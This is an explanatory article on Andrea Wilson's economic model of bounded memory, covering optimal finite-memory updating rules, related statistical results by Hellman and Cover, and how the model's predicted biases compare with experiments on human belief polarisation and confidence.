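# Andrea Wilson's model of bounded memory and biased information processing

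## The decision problem and what a finite memory is

Andrea Wilson's model of bounded memory, from economic theory, describes how someone should judge a yes-or-no question from a long run of evidence with only a small, fixed amount of memory. A juror in a long trial, for example, hears witnesses for weeks and cannot remember all the testimony. The juror keeps only a grade of conviction from one day to the next: sure of innocence, leaning towards innocence, undecided, leaning towards guilt, or sure of guilt. Each witness may shift the grade, and any information the shift doesn't record is lost. Wilson asks which rule for moving between the grades gives the best chance of a correct verdict at the end. The best rule resembles prejudice, since it ignores most evidence once the juror has reached either end of the scale.

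Wilson received a doctorate from Princeton in 2004 and later held assistant professorships at New York University, Harvard and Chicago, according to a short biography from the Becker Friedman Institute. Course slides from Columbia University date the paper to 2002, two years before the doctorate. The working paper that sets out the model in full, Wilson (2003), *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, is dated 29 April 2003. *Econometrica* published the final article, Wilson (2014), under the same title. The working paper is simpler, with two kinds of signal and even prior odds for most of its length. The final article allows many kinds of signal, uneven priors and unequal losses from different mistakes, and it uses M where the working paper uses N.

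### The model

The state of the world is either H (high) or L (low), and it never changes. The agent initially thinks the two are equally likely. At the start of each period, the process stops with a fixed termination probability η. When it stops, the agent must choose action H or L, and earns 1 if the action matches the state of the world and 0 otherwise. If the process continues, the agent receives a signal, h or l. Signals are independent given the state of the world, and each is correct with probability ρ, the signal accuracy, which is above one half.

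The agent receives (1 − η)/η signals on average, or 99 when η is 0.01. Wilson concentrates on small η, where the agent expects plenty of evidence but does not know when it will end.

So far this is a textbook problem. The restriction is that the agent has only N memory states, numbered 1 to N, and the current memory state is all that it retains of past signals. In the language of computer science the memory is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states that changes state in response to inputs. The agent picks three things in advance:

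- a starting memory state, or a lottery over several;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of moving from memory state i to memory state j after each signal;
- an action rule, which gives the probability of choosing H if the process stops in memory state i.

An optimal memory is a choice of all three that maximizes the expected payoff. Because the payoff is 1 or 0, the expected payoff is the probability of a correct action.

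Memory is the agent's only limitation. It can work out the best rule, however hard the calculation, and it never forgets which rule it chose. Wilson suggests thinking of the memory states as N possible beliefs and the transition rule as the agent's version of updating. In a related 1991 model by the economist James Dow, a shopper looks for the lowest price but remembers only which of a few categories each price falls into.

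### What a full record would require

The benchmark is the full-record Bayesian, an agent who remembers every signal and updates by Bayes' rule. There are 2^t possible sequences after t signals, and Wilson observes that such an agent needs infinitely many memory states if each sequence counts as one.

With two symmetric signals, order doesn't matter, so it is enough to track k, the number of h-signals minus the number of l-signals. The odds on H are then (ρ/(1 − ρ))^k. But because the process has no last period, k can reach any integer, and no fixed number N of memory states is enough to store it.

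The agent in the model also has no clock. Its transition rule is the same in every period, and it cannot tell a visit to memory state 3 after four signals from one after four hundred. The lack of a clock is better seen as part of the memory limit than as an extra handicap, since tracking time takes memory. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023) point out in their survey of the field, *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, that a rule that varies over n periods amounts to a fixed rule plus a counter, which takes on the order of log n bits. They add that a free clock leads to absurd results, because with unlimited data, three memory states are then enough to tell two hypotheses apart with arbitrarily little error. Wilson found something similar in a 2013 draft, *Optimal Snap Judgements*. According to its abstract on Wilson's web page *Research*, small automata perform badly when signals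 are very noisy, but two memory states bring the agent arbitrarily close to the Bayesian payoff if it can also track calendar time.

### The belief that belongs to a memory state

A memory state is only a label until someone works out what being in it implies. Let g_t(i|H) be the probability that the agent is in memory state i at the start of period t if the state of the world is H. The probability that the process ends in memory state i is then

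f_H(i) = Σ η(1 − η)^t g_t(i|H), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

and f_L(i) is the same sum for L. With equal priors, the probability of H given that the agent finds itself in memory state i is

π(i) = f_H(i) / (f_H(i) + f_L(i)).

In the smallest case, a juror has two memory states, starts in 1, moves to 2 after any h-signal and returns to 1 after any l-signal. Suppose ρ is 0.6 and η is 0.01. The juror is in memory state 2 only when the last signal was h, so π(2) is exactly 0.6. In memory state 1 the belief is about 0.402, slightly above the 0.4 that a last signal of l would justify, because the process sometimes ends before any signal has arrived.

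A juror in memory state 2 may have heard ninety witnesses for the defence and then one for the prosecution. The juror's belief is still 0.6, which is correct for someone who knows only the rule and the current memory state. The agent applies Bayes' rule throughout the model, but to very coarse information. A Bayesian who remembered all 99 such signals would be right about 98 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for this juror.

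The transition rule moves the agent between memory states and also determines what each one means, because changing the rule anywhere alters the mix of histories that lead to a given memory state. The agent therefore cannot choose the rule one memory state at a time.

### Whether a forgetful agent keeps to its plan

A decision problem has imperfect recall when the agent loses information it once held. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) showed in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* that in such problems the best available plan can still look wrong when the time comes to carry it out.

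Their example is a driver who sits in a bar at night and plans the trip home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. A driver who passes both ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver will not remember having passed one. If the driver continues at each exit with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest at p = 2/3. Under this plan, the driver reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so the natural belief on reaching an exit is 3/5 that it is the first. With that belief, the best p from here on is 1/3. The driver has learned nothing new and has the same preferences as before, yet would now like to turn off twice as often as planned.

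Wilson's agent is absentminded in the same way, because it returns to the same memory state many times and cannot tell the visits apart. This matters because if an agent would abandon the optimal rule as soon as it had to apply it, the rule would be a poor guide to how forgetful people behave.

Theorem 1 of Wilson's working paper shows that every optimal memory is incentive compatible. When an agent in memory state i updates the belief π(i) with a new signal, no memory state offers a higher expected payoff than the one the rule prescribes. The action rule meets a similar condition, since the agent chooses H only in memory states where π(i) is at least one half.

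The standard of consistency here is Piccione and Rubinstein's modified multiself consistency, which treats the agent at each moment as a separate self who takes the conduct of all the other selves as given. Even the driver's plan from the bar passes this test. If the driver assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first exit and expects the other self to turn off with probability 1/3, turning off and driving on are both worth 8/5, so a single departure from the plan gains nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that optimal strategies always pass this test, but they did not think it settled the matter. A driver could just as well reason that whatever seems right at this exit will also seem right at the other one. The only stable plan is then to turn off with probability 5/9, which is worse than the plan made in the bar. Theorem 1 covers only one-off departures, so it offers no assurance about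 an agent who reasons in this second way.

The theorem depends on η being constant. Since the process is equally likely to stop in any period it reaches, the chance of ending in memory state i is proportional to the number of periods the agent expects to spend there. The same belief, π(i), is therefore correct both for choosing the final action and for responding to a signal before the process stops. In memory state i, the agent also faces the same future no matter how many periods have passed.

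Wilson names two changes under which the result fails. One is a known deadline with no chance of stopping earlier. The best move then depends on how many periods remain, and the agent may want to deviate because its memory state reveals something about the time. This is in slight tension with Piccione and Rubinstein's proof, which makes no exception for deadlines. The difference is probably that their beliefs cover every moment at which the agent might be in a given memory state, whereas π(i) refers to the moment the process ends, and the two differ without a constant η.

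The other change is to add discounting to η, so that a correct action is worth less the later it comes. The plan then gives more weight to early endings, but the beliefs do not, because discounting does not change how likely the agent is to have reached memory state i early or late. In effect, the agent uses a higher η when planning than when forming beliefs. With perfect recall the problem never arises, since any discount can be combined with η.

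By 2014 this consistency result had become the organising idea of the work. In the *Econometrica* version of *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, the optimal rule is an equilibrium of a game in which a different player controls each memory state in each period. All the players want the same thing, like staff in an organisation who follow simple standing instructions. In *Supplement to "Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing"*, Wilson (2014) uses the result to prove that an extra memory state strictly raises the best payoff. She adds a state that the old rule never enters, which leaves the payoff unchanged, and then finds a player who would gain by moving into it. The old rule is therefore not an equilibrium of the enlarged game, so a better rule must exist. The argument requires that the strongest signals for H and for L not be too unequal in strength, which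 always holds once η is small enough.

### The 1970 predecessor

The statistical core of the problem is much older. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, studied an observer who must decide between two hypotheses on the basis of independent draws and has m memory states to summarise them. A fixed rule, possibly random, updates the memory after each draw, and a fixed decision function names a hypothesis in each memory state. The main difference from Wilson is that the data never stop. Hellman and Cover judge a rule by its long-run probability of error as the number of draws goes to infinity, and the lowest level to which any rule can push that error is

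P* = [2(p₀p₁γ^(m−1))^(1/2) − 1] / (γ^(m−1) − 1).

Here p₀ and p₁ are the prior probabilities of the two hypotheses, and γ is the largest likelihood ratio any observation can have, divided by the smallest. It measures how far the strongest evidence for one hypothesis is from the strongest evidence for the other, so observations of intermediate strength do not enter the formula.

The formula applies when γ^(m−1) is at least the prior odds in favour of the more likely hypothesis. When the two are equal, P* is the prior probability of the less likely hypothesis, an error rate the observer could achieve by ignoring the data.

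With equal priors the expression shrinks to 1/(γ^((m−1)/2) + 1), the form that Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, uses. In Wilson's two-signal case γ is (ρ/(1 − ρ))², and the minimum error becomes

P* = 1 / (1 + (ρ/(1 − ρ))^(m−1)).

This is also the error that Wilson's agent approaches as η goes to zero. At a signal accuracy of 0.6, the error is 40 percent with two memory states, 31 percent with three, 16.5 percent with five and just under 4 percent with nine. Each added memory state multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, the same factor by which one more favourable signal raises the odds for a Bayesian who remembers every signal. The Bayesian's error goes to zero as the data accumulate, but with a fixed m the error stays above zero unless a single observation can be conclusive.

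Berg and colleagues recount that research on such machines continued for a few decades, largely lapsed, and has revived in recent years. In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026) extend the 1970 result to an opponent who chooses each observation's distribution after seeing the machine's past memory states, and determine the minimum error to within one memory state.

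Hellman and Cover also found that in general no rule attains P*. Some rules come arbitrarily close, but they need random transitions. An observer with endless data can therefore always do slightly better than any given rule. Wilson's termination probability removes this difficulty. She proves in the 2003 paper that an optimal memory exists for any η above zero.

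## What the optimal memory does, and why

When the termination probability is small and the agent has at least three memory states, the best rule starts the agent in the middle state. The agent moves up one state after every h-signal and down one after every l-signal, until it reaches state 1 or N. From there, an opposing signal moves it back one state only with a small probability, and otherwise it stays. When the process stops, the agent chooses L if it is below the middle state and H if it is above. In the middle state it always makes the same choice, and either choice is optimal.

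Wilson proves this as Theorem 3 of the 2003 paper, for two symmetric signals and an odd N. The probability of leaving an extreme memory state falls to zero as η does, but more slowly. The agent might seem unresponsive over a hundred signals, but over the whole process it will almost certainly move from one end of the scale to the other.

With only two memory states there is no middle to avoid, and the agent does best to switch after every opposing signal.

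### Three memory states worked through

The smallest case that shows the whole mechanism has three memory states. Let x be the probability that the agent leaves an extreme memory state when a signal contradicts it. Wilson's proof treats the end of the process as a restart, which sends the agent back to its starting memory state with probability η each period. The probabilities f_H(i) are then the long-run shares of time in each memory state. In the long run the agent must enter memory state 3 as often as it leaves, so if H is true

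(1 − η)ρ f_H(2) = [η + (1 − η)(1 − ρ)x] f_H(3).

If L is true, ρ and 1 − ρ change places. By symmetry the agent is equally likely to end in the middle in either state of the world, so dividing one equation by the other gives the odds on H in memory state 3:

f_H(3)/f_L(3) = [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [η + (1 − η)ρx] / [η + (1 − η)(1 − ρ)x].

The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) is the evidence from the h-signal that brought the agent there. The other factor is the evidence from the agent having stayed there. If L were true, l-signals would arrive more often and would have driven the agent out sooner. When x is zero, l-signals cannot drive the agent out, so staying provides no evidence and this second factor equals 1. When x is much larger than η, it is close to ρ/(1 − ρ), so staying is almost as strong evidence as a second h-signal.

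For a signal accuracy of 0.6 and η = 0.0001, which means about 10,000 signals on average, the equations give these results:

| Chance of leaving an extreme after an opposing signal (x) | Chance of ending in the middle | Belief in H in memory state 3 | Chance of a correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31.6% | 0.692 | 0.632 |
| 1.4% | 0.65% | 0.691 | 0.690 |
| 1% | 0.47% | 0.691 | 0.690 |
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 0.632 | 0.632 |
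| 0 | 0.01% | 0.600 | 0.600 |

An agent that always responds is well informed in the extreme states, but nearly a third of the time the process ends while it is in the middle state, where it can only guess. An agent that never responds after its first signal avoids the middle state but relies entirely on that signal. Responding one time in a hundred avoids nearly all of both losses. The limit for any three-state rule as η goes to zero is 0.692.

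A positive x is not enough. When x equals η, as in the fourth row, restarts are about as common as exits, and much of the evidence from staying is lost.

The time the agent spends in the middle grows in proportion to x, while the loss of information at the extremes grows in proportion to η/x. The sum of two such costs is smallest when x is proportional to the square root of η. Wilson's 2003 proof uses exits of this size to show that the limiting payoff is attainable, and in the 2014 supplement Wilson solves the symmetric three-state case exactly:

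x = [√(η(2 − η)) − η] / (1 − η).

This is roughly √(2η), whatever the signal accuracy. It is 13 percent when η is 0.01, 1.4 percent when η is 0.0001 and 0.14 percent when η is one in a million. Because it falls more slowly than η, it grows from 13 times η to 140 times and then to about 1,400 times. At 1.4 percent, the agent still changes sides about 30 times in 10,000 signals.

Even this rule is slightly suboptimal. The supplement shows that perfect symmetry wastes the middle memory state, because a belief of exactly one half favors neither action. If the agent always chooses H in the middle, it gains a little by leaving memory state 3 more readily and memory state 1 less readily, because it then ends in the middle more often when H is true. The gain disappears as η goes to zero.

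### What more memory is worth

For any odd N of three or more, the chance of a correct action approaches

1 / (1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ)^(N−1))

from below as η goes to zero. This is one minus Hellman and Cover's minimum error for endless data and equal priors, so uncertainty about when the evidence will end costs the agent almost nothing, provided the end is probably far off.

If the extreme memory states were absorbing, meaning that the agent could never leave them, the exponent would be only (N − 1)/2. The agent's chance of being right would then equal the chance that a gambler who starts halfway between ruin and a target, and wins each round with probability ρ, reaches the target first. With five memory states and a signal accuracy of 0.6, the chance of being right approaches 0.835 with the optimal memory and 0.692 with the absorbing one, which is no better than the optimal memory does with three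 states.

The exponent N − 1 comes from counting arrows in a standard formula for random processes, which Wilson uses to write the long-run weight of memory state N as a sum over "trees". Each tree has N − 1 arrows, one out of every other memory state, arranged so that all routes lead to N. Each arrow stands for a move that the agent makes after some signal. No such move can be more than ρ/(1 − ρ) times as likely under H as under L, so a tree's weight can be at most (ρ/(1 − ρ))^(N − 1) times as large under H as under L. Restarts are equally likely in both states of the world, so they contribute a factor of 1. To reach the bound, the agent must move in response to signals far more often than it restarts. It must also move one step at a time, since a jump would let it reach the top on fewer h-signals.

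The same calculation gives the belief held in each memory state. In the limit, the odds on H in memory state i are (ρ/(1 − ρ))^(2i−N−1). With five memory states and an accuracy of ρ = 0.6, the probabilities of H are 0.165, 0.308, 0.5, 0.692 and 0.835.

These are the beliefs of someone who remembers exactly N − 1 signals, of which i − 1 are h and the rest l. Moving up one memory state is like replacing a remembered l-signal with an h-signal, which changes the odds by a factor of 2.25 instead of the 1.5 that one signal justifies. Wilson compares this with psychological theories in which memory has limited room and new facts displace old ones. Only the beliefs are similar, because the agent keeps no list of signals.

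### Only the strongest signals move the memory

Theorem 7 of the 2003 paper allows any finite number of signals of different strengths, ranked by likelihood ratio. For small η, an agent in an interior memory state (any state except 1 and N) ignores all signals except the strongest one for H and the strongest one for L, however informative the others are.

Suppose one witness in ten is right 80 percent of the time, the rest are right 60 percent of the time, and the juror can tell them apart. A juror with three memory states who responds only to the good witnesses approaches a 94.1 percent chance of a correct verdict as η goes to zero. One who treats all witnesses alike approaches only 72.7 percent. Only two moves separate the lowest memory state from the highest, so each should rest on the best evidence available. The juror has to wait longer for good witnesses, but this barely reduces the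 chance of a correct verdict when the trial is likely to be very long.

This reasoning fails in a short trial. If η is 0.2, the juror hears four witnesses on average and usually hears no good one. Ignoring the weaker witnesses gives at best 58.7 percent, while responding to every witness, and leaving an extreme memory state half the time when a witness contradicts it, gives 61.8 percent.

If the strongest signals for H and L differ in strength, the payoff formula holds with the geometric mean of their strengths in place of ρ/(1 − ρ). Suppose a forensic match turns up 40 percent of the time if the defendant is guilty and 10 percent if innocent, while an alibi turns up 20 percent of the time if guilty and 45 percent if innocent. The match favours guilt by a factor of 4 and the alibi favours innocence by a factor of 2.25, so the geometric mean is 3. With three memory states, the juror approaches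 a 90 percent chance of being right whether the defendant is guilty or innocent.

To achieve this balance, the juror has to treat the two extremes differently. The exit probabilities in Wilson's proof imply that a juror convinced of guilt should respond to an alibi 4/9 as often as one convinced of innocence responds to a match. The belief in innocence rests on weaker evidence, so it has to be easier to overturn.

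### What the 2014 version adds

The published article describes the optimal rule in terms of beliefs, and Hu (2022) restates it in *Forgetful updating and stubborn decision-makers*. Each memory state is optimal for an interval of beliefs. After a signal, the agent updates the belief associated with its current memory state and moves to the memory state whose interval contains the updated belief. At a boundary between two intervals, the two memory states are equally good and the agent may randomise between them.

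In the five-state example, the boundaries between memory states approach 0.229, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.771 as η goes to zero. An agent in memory state 5 believes H with probability 0.835. An l-signal lowers this to 0.771, exactly the boundary between memory states 4 and 5, so the agent loses nothing by staying in memory state 5, even though it interprets the signal correctly.

The later version also settles a question left open by the 2003 theorem for many signals, which says only that interior memory states respond to the strongest signals with positive probability. Wilson's supplement calls a memory state "fluid" in a given direction if the agent always moves when the relevant signal arrives, and "sticky" if the agent moves only sometimes.

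Which of the two applies depends on how common the strongest signals are. The product of a signal's probabilities under H and L is 0.04 for the forensic match and 0.09 for the alibi, so the match is rarer. For small η, the supplement's result implies that a juror in an interior memory state always moves towards guilt after a match, but may ignore some alibis in a block of neighbouring memory states. Ignoring some of the more common signals plausibly makes up for their frequency.

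Interior memory states can also be sticky with symmetric signals if the prior is skewed enough. For equal stakes and an accuracy of 0.6, the supplement's condition holds when the prior odds on H exceed about 5 to 1. Some interior states then respond only sometimes to l-signals. This matters only to an agent with enough memory, because an agent with three memory states and a small η should ignore the evidence and choose H once the prior odds pass that same 5 to 1. With five memory states, the cutoff for ignoring the evidence rises to about 26 to 1.

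An additional memory state can be useless when η is large. In one of the supplement's examples, the prior leans towards L and the h-signal is much stronger than the l-signal. Its conditions hold, for instance, when the h-signal has probability 0.5 under H and 0.1 under L, the prior on H is 0.487, and η = 0.8. The agent starts out ready to choose L and switches permanently to H after the first h-signal. This rule needs only two memory states, and a third does not improve it.

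### Why chance helps

A rational agent may randomise whether to respond to a signal, because this makes a change of memory state rare without the agent having to keep count of anything. Hellman and Cover's near-optimal rules for endless data work in the same way. Managoli and Prabhakaran describe them as a counter that moves only on the most informative observations and seldom leaves its end states. With endless data, making exits still rarer always helps a little, but in Wilson's model η limits how rare they should be.

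Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, showed that for any number m, there are problems in which every deterministic rule with m memory states does little better than guessing, while a randomised rule with two states is almost always right.

A coin that is either fair or lands heads 99.9 percent of the time shows why an observer with limited memory should respond to weak evidence only some of the time. Suppose the observer has two memory states, "fair" and "biased", and thinks the two kinds of coin are equally likely. A tail is strong evidence for "fair", so the observer should move there at once, but a head is only weak evidence for "biased". If the observer moves back after every head, a fair coin leads to the wrong answer half the time, and the overall error is about 25 percent. If the observer never moves back, a single tail from the biased coin causes a permanent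 mistake. Moving back with a probability of about 3 percent after each head cuts the overall error to 3.1 percent.

A deterministic observer could get a similar effect by waiting for a long run of heads, but counting the run takes memory. A deterministic machine cannot make any move rarer than the rarest observation that triggers it. *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2020) bounds how quickly such a machine's error can fall as memory states are added. For this coin, the bound implies that each additional state eventually divides the error by at most about 1.9, compared with about 32 for a randomised machine. The deterministic machine therefore needs more than five times as many states to reach the same error. It could extract random bits from the coin tosses, but storing them would also take memory.

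Hellman found in 1972 that the advantage of randomisation looks much smaller when memory is measured in bits. For any problem, there is a fixed number b such that a deterministic rule with b extra bits beats the best randomised rule, however large the memory is. This is compatible with the 1971 result because b depends on the problem and has no upper limit across problems.

For Wilson's symmetric signals, doing without randomisation takes less than one extra bit of memory, because 2(N − 1) deterministic memory states can match the limit for N randomised ones. For example, a plain counter responds to every signal and chooses according to which half of the scale it is in. Hellman's formula gives this counter an error of 16.5 percent with eight memory states and a signal accuracy of 0.6, which is the limit for five memory states with randomisation.

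## The predicted biases compared with experiments on people

Wilson's working paper derives four biases from the optimal rule. The agent is slow to abandon a firm conclusion, gives early signals too much weight in the short run, and can move further in its beliefs from another agent who sees the same evidence. It is also too confident after a little evidence and too cautious after a lot. Wilson relied on published experiments rather than running her own, so how well the predictions match people's behavior depends on how closely those experiments resemble the model.

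### Holding on to a conclusion

In the earlier three-state example, with an accuracy of 0.6 and η = 0.0001, one h-signal takes the agent to memory state 3, and each l-signal after that has only a 1.4 percent chance of moving it out. After ten l-signals in a row, there is an 87 percent chance that the agent is still in state 3, where it gives H a probability of 69.1 percent. A Bayesian who remembered every signal would give H a probability of 2.5 percent.

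An early leaning also makes the agent more likely to become convinced of the wrong answer. If L is true and the agent has five memory states, it has a 31 percent chance of reaching state 5 before state 1 when it starts from the middle, and a 58 percent chance when it starts from state 4, where it already leans towards H. Wilson points out that a full-record Bayesian also eventually stops responding to evidence, but only when virtually certain. The five-state agent stops at a belief of 0.835.

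Psychologists have found that people favour their own side, but by a different process from the one in Wilson's model. In the two experiments in Edwards and Smith's *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker. Taber and Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* reports similar behaviour on affirmative action and gun control. Their participants also looked for confirming arguments when they could choose whose arguments to read.

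Wilson's agent does none of this, and stays in the same memory state after most opposing signals. People who were only saving memory would have little reason to spend longer studying opposing arguments.

### The order of the evidence

The order of signals can change what Wilson's agent believes. Suppose the agent has five memory states and starts in the middle one. If the sequence is h, h, l, l, the two h signals move it to memory state 5, where it will probably stay through the two l signals and end with a belief of 0.835. The sequence l, l, h, h will probably leave it in memory state 1, with a belief of 0.165. A full-record Bayesian is unaffected by order and has a belief of 0.5 after either sequence.

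Theorem 4 of the working paper compares runs that begin with a block of h-signals to runs that end with the same block. If η is small enough for the length of the run, the block raises the expected belief in H more when it comes first. An early block brings the agent closer to memory state N before any l-signals can take it to memory state 1, and over a short run the agent probably stays at whichever extreme it reaches first.

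In a long enough run with η fixed, the closing block has the larger effect, because the agent has moved between the extremes so often that its early position no longer matters. The latest signals can still move it from its current position.

In the three-state example, the effect of the first signal halves about every 95 signals, and after about 590 signals the latest one has a larger effect. Even then, a final h-signal raises the expected belief by only about a quarter of a percentage point, because the agent is nearly always in an extreme memory state. The long-run bias towards recent evidence therefore arises mostly because the effect of early evidence fades.

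Wilson's support for this pattern is mostly anecdotal. She mentions the care job applicants take over first impressions, and borrows an example from the economist Matthew Rabin, in which a teacher judges a student's odd answer creative or stupid depending on the student's earlier work. But Wilson's agent, unlike the teacher, never interprets the same signal in different ways. For the long run, she notes that people remember recent events most vividly, but her agent stores no individual events and so cannot recall any of them vividly. A sharper test would vary the length of the run and the chance of stopping, because the model predicts when recent signals should begin to outweigh early ones.

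### Polarisation on shared evidence

Wilson's example of polarisation concerns capital punishment. H means that it deters crime and L that it does not. Two people with five memory states each read the same four research reports, which support L, H, H and L in that order. The opponent of capital punishment starts in memory state 2 and the proponent in memory state 4, presumably because they have seen different evidence in the past. With a signal accuracy of 0.6 and a very small η, their most likely paths are:

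| | Start | After L | After H | After H | After L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's memory state | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opponent's belief in H | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Proponent's memory state | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Proponent's belief in H | 0.692 | 0.500 | 0.692 | 0.835 | 0.835 |

The opponent reaches an extreme memory state with the first report and ignores the rest. The proponent is still in an interior state when the two H-reports arrive, so the proponent responds to both, but has stopped responding by the last report. A Bayesian who remembered every report would end with the same belief as before, because the reports cancel out.

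The order H, L, L, H also moves both people outwards. In each of the other four possible orders of two H-reports and two L-reports, one person moves outwards and the other returns to the start. More generally, Theorem 5 shows that any two agents in different interior memory states have some chance of moving apart in this way after a long enough sequence. The chance is higher the closer either of them starts to an extreme, and is very small when N is large.

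The example comes from an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, describe the experiment's design and results in an appendix. The experimenters surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 24 firm proponents and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The experimenters varied which conclusion and which method came first.

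For each study, the students read a card with the result and rated how far their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the method and its critics, judged the quality of the study, wrote a short essay and rated the change again. The table gives the average reported change. Positive numbers indicate a shift toward more support for capital punishment.

| | Proponents | Opponents |
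|---|---|---|
| Study for deterrence, result only | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Study against deterrence, result only | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Study for deterrence, with details and criticism | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Study against deterrence, with details and criticism | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| Both studies, with details and criticism | +1.5 | −1.7 |

When the students knew only the results, both groups shifted their views toward the evidence. Their views diverged after they read the details. Proponents rated the study supporting deterrence 3.1 points higher in quality than the one against it, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. Two of the experimenters later explained in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) that students noticed obvious flaws in both studies but used them to discount a result only when they disliked it.

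This fits Wilson's model badly. Her two agents agree on what each report says and how reliable it is, whereas the students disagreed about the quality of the studies. Each group also reported moving towards its own side even after reading the study that contradicted its view. In the model, an L-report can leave an agent's belief unchanged, but it never makes the agent more confident of H.

Two reports also cannot polarise a pair of agents as four can. If the L-report comes first, the opponent moves to memory state 1 and stays there, while the proponent drops to 3 and returns to 4. If the H-report comes first, only the proponent ends up in a more extreme state. Group averages could still diverge in an experiment that uses both orders, because half of each group would become more extreme and the other half would end up where they began. The model predicts that only people who see the study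 that supports their view first will become more extreme. The averages in the table combine both orders, so they cannot show whether this happened.

It is also doubtful whether the students' attitudes polarised at all, because they reported their own change instead of giving their opinion before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, ran four studies and found polarisation on capital punishment when people reported their own change. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes before and after has found polarisation on average. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that individuals do move from a moderate view to an extreme one, but infrequently, and that some apparent polarisation is people with no view settling on a moderate one.

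Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure online with 50 proponents and 68 opponents. Self-reported change again went in opposite directions, by +2.6 and −3.1 points. These people were one arm of a larger experiment, which had 686 participants according to *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. The other participants read two reports for deterrence, two against, two inconclusive ones, or an inconclusive report paired with one for or against deterrence. Random assignment allowed the experiment to measure the effect of the evidence itself, which the 1979 design could not do because everyone saw the same mixture.

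Both groups changed their beliefs in the direction of the evidence. Among proponents and opponents alike, people who read two reports supporting deterrence rated their belief in it about one point higher on a seven-point scale than people who read two reports against it. In this experiment and two others, on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence. These results are consistent with Wilson's model, in which nobody's beliefs move against the evidence, but they leave much less of the human behaviour that Theorem 5 was meant to explain.

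The results fit the model less well when people are split by how extreme their initial attitudes to capital punishment were. In the model, an agent at an extreme memory state should barely respond to reports of either kind, because it cannot move further out and seldom moves back. Yet each report against deterrence lowered belief in it by 0.31 points among people with the most extreme attitudes, compared with 0.24 among the rest. Each report in favour raised belief by 0.15 points among the most extreme and 0.25 among the rest, though the first estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. An extreme survey answer need not correspond to an extreme memory state, but the people who should have responded least clearly did respond to the reports against deterrence.

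Biased judgement of evidence is much better supported than polarisation. Guess and Coppock reproduced it, and *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) treats it as well established. People can even disagree about what the evidence contains. Vallone and colleagues showed 144 students the same 36 minutes of television news about the 1982 Beirut massacre. Pro-Israeli students classed 16 percent of the references to Israel as favourable and 57 percent as unfavourable, while pro-Arab students classed 42 percent as favourable and 26 percent as unfavourable.

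People can still learn from a study they consider poor. Guess and Coppock cite Gerber and Green (1999), *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, for this possibility. It may be why biased ratings so often occur without polarisation. In Wilson's model, by contrast, people polarise without disagreeing about the evidence.

### Confidence after weak and strong evidence

With five memory states and a signal accuracy of 0.6, one h-signal moves the agent from the middle state to state 4, where its belief is 0.692. Bayes' rule gives 0.6, so the agent is overconfident at first, because each step counts for two signals. But its belief can never exceed 0.835, which is the correct belief when h-signals outnumber l-signals by four. For a lead of six, Bayes' rule gives 0.919, and the agent is underconfident.

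Theorem 6 generalises this. The agent is always underconfident when the surplus is larger than N − 1. When the surplus is smaller, it is almost always overconfident if η is small enough. Overconfidence here means only that the belief is too far from one half, possibly on the wrong side. For example, after the signals l, l, h, h, h, the five-state agent is probably still in memory state 1 with a belief of 0.165, although the evidence slightly favours H.

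Wilson compares this with a review by Griffin and Tversky (1992), who tried to reconcile experiments in which people drew overly cautious conclusions from large samples with others in which people drew radical conclusions from small ones. Wilson also quotes their account of a task in which people tried to tell European from American handwriting. They were right 51 percent of the time and greatly overconfident, whereas easy questions often produced underconfidence. The direction of these errors agrees with Theorem 6, though the handwriting task did not involve a stream of signals.

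*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) allows a more exact comparison. In the simplest part of the experiment, 500 people saw one signal and judged which of two equally likely possibilities was true. The researchers used 16 levels of signal accuracy. A survey of 21 earlier papers listed more than 500 experimental treatments, none with an accuracy below 0.6. People inferred too much from signals with an accuracy below 0.6 and too little from those with an accuracy of two-thirds or more. The researchers estimated that the switch from overinference to underinference came at 0.64.

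Their fitted curve relates perceived to actual signal strength, measured as the logarithm of the odds. The table converts this curve into beliefs and compares them with those of Wilson's agent, which has three or more memory states, starts in the middle and expects a very long process.

| Signal accuracy (and correct belief) | Belief implied by the curve for people | Wilson's agent |
|---|---|---|
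| 0.51 | 0.519 | 0.520 |
| 0.55 | 0.565 | 0.599 |
| 0.64 | 0.641 | 0.760 |
| 0.80 | 0.755 | 0.941 |
| 0.90 | 0.832 | 0.988 |

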